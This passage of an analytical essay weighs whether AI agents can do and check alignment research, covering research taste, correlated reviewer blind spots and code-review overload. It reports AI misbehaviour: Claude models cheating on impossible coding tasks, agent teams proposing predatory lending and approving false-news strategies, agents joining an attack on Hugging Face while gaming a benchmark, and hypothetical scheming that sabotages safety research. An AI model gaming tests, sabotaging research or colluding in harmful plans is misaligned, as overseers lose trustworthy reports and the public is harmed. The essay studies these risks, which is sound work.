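The opposite forecast is that AI systems will acquire research taste through training and search, as they have acquired other skills. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 469*, wrote in August that AI systems were showing "early signs of scientific research taste", citing an open model that Inherent had trained to work as a scientist. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells AI systems for research. *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, a post on a personal blog, describes a test of how well Claude models choose the next step in a research project. Each model saw the work up to the point where the human researcher took a detour, then proposed what to do next. Another Claude model, which knew how the project had turned out, judged whether the human's or the AI's step was better. It preferred Opus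 4.7's step in 50% of cases and Claude Mythos's in 60%.

The blogger concluded that human researchers' taste was no longer better than AI's. But if the test used only projects with a detour, it selected moments when people had chosen badly, so a model could win often without having better judgement overall. Choosing the next step is also much easier than choosing a research agenda, because somebody has already decided the project's purpose.

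Africa had allowed that search might replace intuition, but search works only if the system can recognise a good direction when it finds one. A co-author of *TASTE*, discussing it on LessWrong, distinguished taste in research that has a clear measure of success from taste in research that doesn't. The co-author expected the first kind to improve by default, because AI companies can easily build benchmarks for it and train on them, but was unsure how much of that improvement would carry over to research that is hard to verify. The co-author also doubted that training on one hard-to-verify benchmark does much for performance on others, since models would probably be much better already if it did.

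Human preferences could also serve as training data. Based on the timings Baig and colleagues report, 92 usable comparisons took about 90 researcher-hours of rating and discussion. At that rate and $150 an hour, 10,000 comparisons would cost about $1.5 million. An AI company could easily afford this, although it would take several years of experienced researchers' time. The harder problem is that the data would contain opinions about proposals but no evidence of which projects worked.

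Agents could eventually supply that evidence by carrying out thousands of small projects. The results would show which kinds of proposal tend to succeed, and developers could train models on them. Africa's forecast is therefore least secure for short experimental projects. It is more secure for agendas on supervising much more capable systems, because nobody can find out within a few days whether such an agenda was worth pursuing. So far the evidence mostly supports the forecast, but it comes from models released by July 2026 and from tests too small to detect a modest improvement.

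A better test would have experienced researchers and AI systems rank the same 50 unpublished proposals before anyone started them. Agents would then carry out all 50, and experts who had not seen the rankings would judge the results. If the AI's favourites did as well as the researchers' favourites on problems without a score, that would be strong evidence that AI systems are acquiring research taste. If models matched researchers' preferences on TASTE but their favourites did worse in this test, they would have learned to imitate researchers without learning what makes a project succeed. Africa would be right if models were still close to chance on both tests in September 2027.

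The proposals would have to be unpublished because a model may remember how published work turned out. *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* tested models with published safety papers, and commenters disagreed about how much such memory had affected its results. Kirgis and colleagues allowed each agent $3,000 for AI models. At that rate, carrying out 50 proposals would cost about $150,000, plus computing and the experts' time. Paying people to spend 100 hours on each would cost $750,000. Human researchers should still carry out a few of the proposals, because the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment dropped reasonable hypotheses after small tests, and a good proposal could fail because of how agents carried it out.

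## How hard is it to check automated alignment research?

If AI agents carry out thousands of research projects, somebody has to decide which results to believe. This matters most for research on whether the next model is safe, because a company may decide to release the model based on its findings. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis and three colleagues at UK AISI argue that such research could convince everyone involved and still be badly wrong, even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone.

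### How honest research can mislead

Bowkis and colleagues criticise a plan that other researchers have proposed in several versions:

1. A company builds agents that can do empirical alignment research and confirms that they are not scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden objective.
2. These agents and human researchers gather evidence on whether the next generation of agents is scheming.
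3. If the evidence is reassuring enough, the company deploys the next generation, which then helps to assess its own successor.
4. People hand over more of the research each time, until agents outperform them at all of it and take primary responsibility.

Each round produces an estimate of the probability that the next generation is not scheming, perhaps as a safety case. The estimate could be wrong because agents sabotage the research. The plan could also fail because nobody finds a way to align the next generation, but then people would at least know they had failed. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with another possibility, in which neither people nor agents notice errors in the research and the company confidently deploys a misaligned system.

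They expect these errors to come from fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, almost anyone can tell whether an AI system has recognised a bus in a picture, even though few people could define what a bus looks like. People are much less reliable at judging what an experiment on a small model implies about a large one. Alignment research requires many such judgements, because nobody can safely put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and see what happens. Researchers have to rely on proxies, such as honesty tests and measurements of a model's internal activity, and decide how much these reveal.

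Combining the evidence is also hard. Suppose a company puts the chance that its next model is scheming at 20%, and agents then write ten papers, each of which would halve the odds on its own. If the papers are independent, the estimate falls to about 1 in 4,000. If all ten rest on the same untested assumption, together they may be little more informative than one, which would leave the estimate at about 11%. A safety case that treated the papers as independent would then understate the risk by a factor of more than 400, even though every paper reported its results correctly.

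Human researchers make such mistakes too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to give up the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't count on later work to correct their mistakes, since a company might deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the error.

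Some researchers disagree. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Leike argues that companies can improve their safeguards step by step as models improve. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough, argues that people can learn from repeated alignment failures because no single new model will gain a decisive advantage. A reply to Leike in *Scalable oversight at Resolution* objects that models that share errors cannot independently correct them. Iteration has worked well for faults that users notice. It will work for scheming only if the early failures are visible and small, and nobody has yet been able to test whether they will be.

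### Why agents' errors may be harder to find

Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why people may miss more errors in agents' research than in each other's. The most convincing is that developers train agents on human approval, which removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.

Agents may also make mistakes that a person would not make. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would tip off the model taking the test. A reviewer used to human colleagues might not think to check the file name. Agents also produce more research, so there are more errors in total and reviewers have less time for each paper. Eventually, some of their arguments may depend on concepts that no person can understand.

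The damage could spread further once agents design the measures as well as trying to score well on them. In the weak-to-strong experiment, people chose the measure, the share of the gap recovered, before agents began. If an agent had designed it and introduced a subtle flaw, every later experiment that used the measure would have had the same flaw.

The evidence for all this is indirect. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and similar results from OpenAI. But people caught these errors, so they are weak evidence of how many went unnoticed. Nobody has yet compared human and AI research on the same questions to see which contains more hidden mistakes.

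### Ten reviewers with one blind spot

A natural response is to add more reviewers, which is cheap if they are AI agents. How much this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose that each of ten reviewers misses a serious flaw 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is

0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.000006,

or about 6 in a million. If they all share one blind spot and otherwise miss nothing, they all miss the flaw 30% of the time, and the other nine reviewers add nothing to the first.

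Real reviewers will be somewhere in between, but even a small shared blind spot makes it far more likely that they all miss the same flaw. If no reviewer can see 5% of flaws, and reviewers miss each of the others independently at a rate that keeps each person's total at 30%, then all ten miss a flaw about 5% of the time. That is more than 8,000 times as often as fully independent reviewers would. The correlation between any two reviewers' misses is only about 0.12, so someone comparing them in pairs could easily conclude that they were nearly independent.

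In this example, three reviewers miss 6.7% of flaws, ten miss 5.0%, and a thousand still miss 5.0%. Adding one reviewer who has a 30% miss rate but does not share the blind spot would cut the 5.0% to 1.5%. A group that uses ten copies of one model as reviewers should therefore look for a different kind of reviewer before adding an eleventh copy.

Bowkis and colleagues point out that agents share weights, training data and training methods. Human reviewers also share biases, and whole fields share assumptions and techniques. Some of these links are obvious, such as when two papers use the same interpretability method. Others may appear suddenly. For example, if a model learned to influence its own training, every paper that had assumed it couldn't would become unreliable at once.

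A group can partly measure how much its reviewers' blind spots overlap by planting known flaws in papers and counting how often the reviewers miss the same ones. This would show whether a second AI model catches flaws that the first misses. It would not reveal blind spots that the people planting the flaws also have.

### The remedies that Bowkis and colleagues propose

Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must learn to do hard-to-supervise tasks reliably, and that training on human approval cannot achieve this. They consider two alternatives.

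One approach is to train agents on an easier task and hope the skill carries over. For instance, an agent that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests might become better at designing experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the agent will learn to predict the wrong thing. Researchers who can't judge the harder task directly will also have trouble finding out whether the skill carried over.

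Scalable oversight often means breaking a hard question into parts that people can judge. In a debate between two AI systems, a judge may need to settle only the one disputed step that the conclusion depends on. Some parts will still be hard to judge, such as how relevant an experiment on one model is to another model. Existing methods also assume that the answers combine in a simple way, so they have no good way to handle answers whose errors are correlated.

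They also suggest experiments that a research group could start now:

- Give non-experts a question that experts can answer, let them check an agent's work with different kinds of help, and see which kind brings them closest to the experts' verdict.
- Take the notes and code from a finished project that is too recent for the model to know about, and see whether agents continue it as well as people did.
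- Have one team instruct an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team use agents to look for them.
- Have agents replace a large body of research with a few new studies designed to capture what it found, so that people have less to read. A separate agent tests these studies by trying to predict the original conclusions from them.

The last of these would increase verification capacity the most, because people would have less to check. It also creates a new risk, since the agent designing the new studies could leave out whatever matters most. Even if the new studies agreed with the original conclusions, the original research could still contain an error.

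### Experiments that can test arguments

Carlsmith is more optimistic, mainly because he thinks much of alignment research resembles ordinary science, in which experts usually come to agree. He credits this agreement to experiments that can prove a theory wrong and to formal methods such as mathematics. Alignment researchers have both, and they can copy a model, alter it and rerun an experiment far more easily than a biologist could with an animal.

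He also sets a lower target than superintelligence: AI systems that do alignment research safely and at least as well as top human experts. He expects their work to be much easier for people to evaluate than that of a vastly superior system. He notes that anyone who thinks people could solve alignment unaided already assumes that people would recognise a good solution.

People accept their colleagues' work partly on trust. Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating a piece of work from evaluating the process that produced it. A reader may believe a physics textbook because the equations make sense, or because respected physicists wrote it. A researcher usually has good reason to think a colleague is trying to get the right answer, but has less evidence of this for an AI agent. Research by agents therefore needs closer inspection than the same work by a trusted colleague.

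Conceptual research worries him most. He proposes automating empirical research first and using it to find better ways of checking conceptual research. Agents could run thousands of experiments on which forms of debate help judges reach correct answers, how behaviour in easy cases predicts behaviour in hard ones, or what happens inside a model when it answers dishonestly. People could then use the best methods to assess arguments that no experiment can settle.

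The approach is sensible, and UK AISI's proposed experiments are largely the kind of work it requires. Its weakness is that researchers can test a debate method only on questions with known answers, and must then judge whether it will also work on questions without them. Carlsmith accepts that agreed answers are scarce in philosophy and similar fields, and that any safety case is partly conceptual. He therefore disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues more about how far to trust evidence from easier tasks than about which tasks are hard.

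Carlsmith expects companies to put a lot of effort into evaluation, because they also need it to sell AI for drug research and business strategy. He doubts this will be enough, since errors may do less harm in those fields and the methods may arrive too late. Alignment groups can still expect to get some checking tools free from commercial work.

### The objection to handing over the work at all

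Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks the plan to have AI do alignment research is unsound from the start. In his October account of The Curve, an AI conference, he describes it as fixing the everyday faults of current AI and then having that AI somehow work out the rest. He argues that alignment touches so much of the world that it is among the hardest things for an AI system to get right, even one that means well. Each system's mistakes then affect the next and are "amplified up the chain". He would rather companies did not pursue the plan, although he says nobody has a better one.

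Errors could accumulate across generations of AI systems. For example, if each generation has an independent 5% chance of introducing a serious error that nobody notices, the chance of at least one such error in ten generations is about 40%. If an early error also made later systems worse at checking, more errors would follow.

In a post, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind disputes the charge that companies want AI to "do our alignment homework". Shah compares using AI for research to hiring. A manager hires people who may be more capable than the manager, and accepts the risk that some will produce work that only looks good, but nobody would say the manager's only plan is to hire people. Shah's own approach is to forecast what AI systems will be able to do, work out how to deal with the risks, and repeat.

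The other argument is that refusing AI's help has risks too. Ryan Greenblatt told Transformer that AI companies fear humanity will be "left in the dust" if people alone do safety research while AI improves itself. Carlsmith similarly argues that human researchers are too few and too slow to keep up unless companies hold back development for a long time.

In a reply to Shah, Daniel Kokotajlo extended the hiring comparison to an imagined non-profit that hires ten thousand copies of one person, each thinking 50 times faster than everyone else, and puts some of them in charge of recruitment. If the copies turned out to be untrustworthy, they could hire more like themselves and eventually push out the founders. Shah answered that human employees also flatter and mislead their managers, and that organisations cope. He agreed, though, that the good behaviour of today's models is little evidence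 about whether more capable ones will scheme.

Shah's comparison is a good defence of using agents for work that people can check, but a weaker defence of letting AI systems approve their successors. Managers can usually tell within a few months whether a new employee is any good, but Kokotajlo's recruiters would also control how anyone found out. Mowshowitz's objection applies most strongly to that second use. It gives no strong reason to stop agents from testing ways to reduce sycophancy, as long as people can verify the results.

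### What happened when output doubled

Even where people can judge each result, they may not have time to judge them all. Software companies have already faced this problem, because AI has made it much faster to write code than to review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked staff to use AI to double the number of code changes each engineer completed. Developers submit these changes as "pull requests", which colleagues normally review before adding them to the product.

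The company reached its target after ten months. The average developer went from 21 changes a month to 44, and the changes were larger. He and colleagues could not assign AI tools at random, so their cautious estimate is that AI raised each developer's output about 1.5-fold. The number of developers also grew, so total changes rose 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many changes to review.

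| Share of changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |
| A person wrote comments | 39% | 21% |

For every 100 changes at the start, there were later about 310. The number that people commented on rose from about 39 to about 65, so the amount of careful human review grew by about two-thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while approving twice as many without comment. The AI tools evidently did not help people review more code carefully, and the number of changes with no human comment roughly quadrupled, from 61 to 245.

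This did not obviously harm the product. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, and bug fixes were no more likely than new features to follow AI-written code. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but warn that these measures miss security problems, outages and code that is hard to maintain. The company also gave its staff unlimited AI tools and had many new projects, so output may grow more slowly elsewhere.

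AI review also creates some work. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to help understand code changes, and 89% checked whether AI reviewers' comments were valid. Interviews for the same study suggest that developers often turn to AI because they already have too much to review.

### How far software review resembles research review

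Much of alignment research is software, so some evidence about code review applies to it directly. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) examined leading open-source AI projects and found that code output had risen while human review comments per line had fallen. They also quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he now barely looks at raw code. They argue that the volume of AI work could overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand.

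Reviewers of both code and research have limited time, see polished work by somebody else and can approve it without reading closely. The software company's experience is therefore good evidence of how research reviewers will behave when they have too much to read, but much weaker evidence that the consequences will be mild. Faulty software often crashes or annoys a customer, and a developer can then reverse the change. But a faulty experiment may produce a plausible number that nobody questions, and other researchers may build on it. Research also takes longer to review, because the reviewer has to consider whether the experiment was the right one as well as whether the code works.

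Reviewers have little information with which to check published research agents. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that carry out at least one stage of research, most of them in computing. Developers had released the code for 83% of the systems, but had released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. They reported a method of checking that a result was new for only 38%. Nine systems chose their next step based on their own results, without human help. Only one of the nine, which predates language models, had an outside check on the results built into that process.

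These figures describe what developers published, and some may have done more checks in private. Two people classifying the systems also agreed less often about novelty checks than about released files. But the missing seeds and logs are easy to fix. A funder could require grantees to release them, which would take almost no effort and make the research much easier for others to check.

### Which checks agents can do

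Replication is the most promising check to automate, because automation that makes experiments easier to run also makes them easier to rerun. Running the original code again is quick and checks whether it produces the reported numbers, but it repeats any mistake in the code. A better check is to have an agent rebuild the experiment from its written description without seeing the code. The agent should use a different company's model where possible, since a copy of the original agent may misread the description in the same way.

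Agents can also audit code and run held-out tests. In the August study by Chen and colleagues, these checks meant that people did not have to inspect 1,601 attempts by hand, but this was possible only because people had already decided what to measure.

| Check | What agents or programs can do | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | Rerun or rebuild the experiment | Whether the experiment supports the claim |
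| Code audit | Find bugs, leaked test questions and forbidden methods | Whether an unforeseen trick breaks the spirit of the rules |
| Held-out test | Score the final method on unseen tasks | Whether the tasks represent the failure that matters |
| Novelty check | Search for earlier work | Whether the difference from earlier work is important |
| Formal proof | Verify every step | Whether the theorem answers the original question |
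| Safety case | List assumptions that several results share | How likely those assumptions are to be wrong |

AI systems can also give opinions on the right-hand column, and some will be useful, but people have no easy way of knowing when to rely on them. Ding and colleagues describe an early chemistry agent, ChemCrow, whose developers found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell the agent's correct results from flawed ones. Current models are much better, but people still need to know whether they can rely on a model's judgement when it is the only check.

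### Methods or people?

For research that can be scored reliably, the capacity to verify results depends mainly on methods. People can reuse a good test on every new result, so hiring more reviewers would waste money.

For most other research, methods help a great deal at first and then reach a limit. Suppose an expert takes ten hours to check a paper, with seven spent rerunning experiments, reading code and searching the literature. If agents take over those seven hours of work, the same experts can check 3.3 times as many papers. Any further increase has to come from more experts, faster judgement or fewer papers that need an expert.

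Sampling can reduce the number of papers that people have to check. If 5% of a thousand papers contain a serious flaw, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. This is enough to discover that a group's standards have slipped, but it leaves most of the flawed papers undetected. Sampling is therefore suitable for routine experiments, but people should individually check the handful of results on which a safety case depends.

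Bodkin and colleagues propose sampling people's understanding as well. An auditor would pick a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help, as in a thesis examination. If they could not, work on it would stop until they could. They would need to understand the design and the code thoroughly, but not to explain why a model behaves as it does, since often nobody can. As far as Bodkin and colleagues know, no leading AI company has committed to such a rule. It is also unclear how burdensome it would be.

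Checking automated alignment research takes skill and practice as well as time. Reviewers have to notice when a measure fails to capture what it is meant to or when ten papers share an assumption, and it helps if they did not all train in the same programme. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming tool understood it less well and were worse at debugging. A group that automates its routine checks may therefore want its junior researchers to keep doing some of them by hand.

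## What do organisations supply that an agenda and a supply of AI labour do not?

One person with a good agenda and a budget for AI agents could now produce a large amount of alignment research without joining or founding an organisation. Three jobs would remain. Somebody has to direct the research by choosing projects, stopping them and combining their results. Somebody has to turn the findings into changes in how companies train and deploy models, or in what governments require. And an independent party has to check the claims and take responsibility for that check. People have mostly done these jobs inside organisations. Whether they still need to is a separate question from the one Hobbhahn and his critics debated in 2023, which was whether the field needs more organisations.

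### Directing research

People write a research agenda before they have any results. They can include a rule for stopping a project, such as a minimum gain on a held-out test, but they can't foresee how one project's results will change the value of another. Suppose a group has one project on detecting lies from a model's internal activity and another on training models to admit their mistakes. If that training makes the detector less accurate, the group may have to drop one project or combine them. Somebody who follows both has to decide, and needs the authority to move money and computing time when colleagues object.

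If agents shorten projects from six months to a week, a group has to decide what to do next about 26 times as often. It could leave some of these decisions to agents, but the agents in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues gave up reasonable hypotheses after small tests and never went back to them.

Senior researchers who can direct research and supervise others are scarce, according to interviews by MATS Research, which runs the MATS training programme. In the last quarter of 2025 it spoke to 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at AI companies, non-profits, think tanks and government bodies. The interviewees said that each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of supervision falls, so even groups with money to grow tended to hire only people who needed little help. These groups relied on references from colleagues they trusted, because a bad hire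 would use up supervision they couldn't spare. Some larger organisations, by contrast, had room for more staff but faced internal limits on headcount.

Some invented figures illustrate how a shortage of supervisors limits growth. Suppose each senior researcher supervises four juniors, one of the four becomes a supervisor after three years, and no senior leaves. The number of seniors then doubles every three years, or grows 26% a year, however many people apply. If AI tools let each senior supervise eight juniors and a quarter of them still become supervisors, growth rises to 44% a year, more than enough for the tenfold growth in eight years that Kidd wanted. But if the tools also do the routine work from which juniors learn, and only one in eight becomes a supervisor, growth falls back to 26%.

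The interviewees said senior engineers were far more effective with AI tools than juniors. An experienced engineer notices when an agent's code has a poor design and tells the agent what to change. Juniors often accept the code, and somebody later has to rewrite it. Organisations expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years, and more people with research taste and strategic judgement who could manage AI systems. Most of the technical organisations also expected "Connectors", MATS's name for people who create new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years, but at the time of the interviews they mainly wanted Iterators.

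These findings are impressions from conversations, and MATS Research describes them that way. It did not measure anyone's output, and it mostly doesn't report how many interviewees held each view. It chose the organisations, and it asked for donations to its training programmes in the same post. When a reader asked how well its 2024 report on the same subject had held up, MATS replied that it had not formally checked. Zurek's account of the mentor shortage relied partly on these interviews, so it does not independently support the findings.

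Some research outside AI safety has found something similar. Texas McCombs' *Workers Better — And Organizations Worse* describes a study that combined simulations with interviews of software staff, from junior developers to chief information officers. The researchers found that AI tools can lead to shortcuts that make later work harder, and that on long projects these shortcuts can cancel much of the early productivity gain. Less experienced workers got more help from AI at first but were worse at spotting the shortcuts. This qualifies the MATS finding, because a manager who looked only at the first few weeks might conclude that juniors gained the most.

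The evidence supports paying for good direction more strongly than it supports paying for a large staff. In its reply to the reader, MATS added that most organisations had one Connector, who founded the organisation to pursue a new agenda, while everyone else iterated on that agenda. If agents can do most of the iterating, such an organisation might need only its founder and a few people to check results.

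### Absorbing the results

A published finding doesn't make a model safer until somebody uses it. An agenda can name the company that ought to use its results, but only people who work there can make the change.

Leading AI companies divide this work between two kinds of job, according to the MATS Research interviews. Researchers test new ideas, and other staff build the successful ones into commercial models. The second kind is hard because a change that reduces harmful answers may also make the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. Interviewees said people could not study this second kind of work outside the companies, which mostly gave the jobs to engineers who already knew their systems.

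The experiments with automated researchers show why the second job is necessary. In the August study by Chen and colleagues, the winning repairs for all ten failures lowered the models' scores for following instructions. A company would have to decide whether less sycophancy was worth that loss, which depends on what its customers do with the model. In April, Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' ideas in Anthropic's training systems and got no clear improvement. Agents could do much of the engineering if a company gave them access to its systems, but its staff would still have to choose between competing aims.

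Governments also use research. Interviewees said that many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist or how officials make policy. The interviewees thought people learn this mainly by working in government.

Managers and other non-research staff do much of the work of absorbing research. In April 2026, Topaz, agucova and Bates argued in *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* that these generalists, who include programme managers, operations staff, grantmakers, chiefs of staff and founders, are now harder to find than researchers. They thought the field already had more good ideas than people able to get companies and governments to adopt them. They also thought AI might automate safety research sooner than most other work, which would make generalists even scarcer by comparison.

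Their figures come from running training programmes and from conversations with about 30 senior leaders:

| | Research | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Fellowship programmes | About 20 | About 7 |
| Fellows expected in 2026 | 2,000 to 2,500 | About 300 |
| People already doing the work | A few thousand | A few hundred |
| Qualified applicants for a typical post | Dozens | Often 0 to 5 |

The first three rows do not show a shortage. The programmes train seven or eight research fellows for every fellow in other work, but the field already employs roughly ten researchers for every generalist, so the two ratios are similar. The last row is better evidence, although it depends on what employers count as qualified. Topaz and colleagues include strong commitment to the mission and knowledge of AI safety among the core requirements, and a group that dropped either would find more candidates. They think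 specialists in finance or law can do without a background in AI safety but programme managers cannot.

The post also announced a three-month residency, run by Kairos and Constellation, to train 15 to 30 generalists, so it was partly an advertisement. Kairos has doubled in size in six months, plans to double again in the next six and is hiring for ten roles. It therefore knows first-hand how hard generalists are to find, but it also has a reason to want funders to believe they are scarce. MATS similarly reported rising demand for people who manage and support research, but Kairos and MATS had both asked people who were trying to hire. Neither tested how much of a programme manager's work an AI agent could do.

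### Can AI agents replace the organisation itself?

If agents could manage one another as well as they run experiments, a funder could buy the whole organisation as software. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea at Anthropic by giving the same task to a single agent and to a team of agents with different roles. All the agents ran Claude Opus 4.1.

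In ten of the twelve tasks, the agents acted as a business consultancy. They played managers, specialists and interns, who emailed one another and wrote a proposal for a client. Each task resembled a case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a real company, so the most profitable plan was usually harmful. An AI judge scored the proposals for business value, using a consulting competition's marking scheme, and for ethics, using the principles that Anthropic trains Claude to follow.

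In the other two tasks, a project manager divided a programming job among coding agents, which approved one another's work. One team built a news recommender that would get more views if it promoted false stories. The other designed a hospital policy for deciding which patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. Programs scored both tasks. Shen and colleagues ran each consultancy task 15 times and each programming task 50 times.

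On average, the teams scored higher on business goals and lower on ethics than the single agents. The gap was especially large when a bank asked how to make more money from consumer loans. On a scale from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35. Shen and colleagues report that the single agent refused to target the most profitable borrowers, because this would be predatory lending, and proposed financial health programmes instead. The team proposed finding customers in poor areas, selling them 18-month loans that refinanced automatically, and handling the bank's compliance so as to attract little attention from regulators.

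Only about a fifth of the difference arises because single agents refused more often and refusals received a perfect ethics score. When Shen and colleagues excluded the refusals, the gap on the original seven-point ethics scale fell from 2.92 points to 2.27. They also had people rate 74 of the consultancy proposals without telling them which came from teams. The teams received an average ethics score of 0.38 and the single agents 0.72. The raters were crowdworkers, not ethicists, and their scores agreed only moderately with the AI judge's.

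The transcripts suggest two causes. When a manager split up a task, agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, tended to ignore any concern that was not in their instructions. Agents who did raise ethical objections had little effect. Their colleagues ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one run of the news task, an agent devised a strategy that maximised false stories and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent approved it without comment, although it had written a more balanced method itself. Adding simple reviews did not close the gap, and the shape of the organisation made little difference across 90 variations with 3 to 16 agents.

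A team of agents doing alignment research could fail in the same way. Its manager might read an agenda that explains why deception matters, then assign one agent to raise a score and another to write the paper. Neither would have a reason to ask whether the score still measured deception. Repeating the aim in every agent's instructions might help. The blog post *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* suggests assigning one agent to track what the whole group is doing. Its author had found in a small experiment that a group of agents drifted into keeping false records, while a single agent in the same scenario did not.

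A newer model made a large difference. Shen and colleagues repeated the tasks with Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated how much lower a team scored for ethics than a single agent:

| Setting | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.48 lower | 0.05 lower |
| Sepsis | 0.15 lower | 0.01 lower |
| News recommendations | 0.14 lower | 0.14 lower |

The teams' advantage in business scores shrank as well, from 0.55 to 0.06 in the consultancy and from 0.16 to 0.01 on sepsis. Because the tasks set profit against ethics, much of the teams' apparent effectiveness was probably a willingness to do harmful but profitable things. The study is therefore weak evidence that teams are better than single agents at ordinary work. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* found that teams of AI agents left to organise themselves did not match their best member, although human teams can.

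Anthropic released both Claude models in 2025, so later ones may have closed the remaining gap. Shen and colleagues also found no consistent gap with two OpenAI models, one of which had trouble sending emails in the right format. But a research group can't assume that its agents will behave the same way in a team as they do alone. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) varied the number of interacting models and found that interaction could magnify their individual biases or reverse their preferences, and that the effect did not grow steadily with group size. A test with five agents may therefore be a poor guide to how fifty would behave.

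Shen and colleagues did not compare their teams with human organisations, which also overlook ethics when they divide up work. Every consultancy task came from a case in which a regulator said a human company had broken the law. The study gives no reason to think people would have written better proposals, but those companies did have to answer to a regulator.

### Answering for the results

An agenda can describe how to test a claim, but readers still have to decide whether to believe whoever ran the test. A company that uses its own agents to check its research is checking itself, and nobody can fine an agent or damage its career. An outside organisation has a reputation to lose and can refuse to endorse a result. It may also notice mistakes that everyone inside the company shares.

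Demand for such organisations grew quickly in 2026, although mostly for checks on AI companies and their models. In July about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports the findings of three outsiders, two from METR (a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models) and Greenblatt of Redwood Research.

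The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth and studied about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models, or roughly $22,000 per person per day. The investigators needed the access because the records were too long for them to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. These had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", and their work was difficult to check.

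OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions for the investigation, which did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. OpenAI could remove from the report anything that was not already public, except the investigators' description of the terms of their work. It gave them a much fuller set of records after they pointed out gaps in the first. METR acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some decisions about how to write the report, but it stands by the conclusions. Shortly before it agreed to these terms, METR had called for independent investigations that would also examine the causes of such incidents and could take weeks or months, The Decoder reports.

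In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to go further and admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work and would publish its risk assessments. It also named two other evaluators, the non-profit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which lists METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

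These arrangements are small and voluntary. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI, which has 200 safety staff by Olson's rough estimate. Anthropic's METR team also has six members, according to a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He objects that six people can't audit a leading AI company because they will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. His security firm may benefit if companies buy more audits, but the software company whose reviewers fell behind its developers suggests that he is right about how much time the reading will take.

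Payment is another difficulty. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Employees may also hesitate to speak openly. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI dismissed three people in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

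Illinois requires annual independent audits of AI developers from 2028, which will create a demand for auditors that does not depend on the companies' goodwill.

### From auditing companies to checking research

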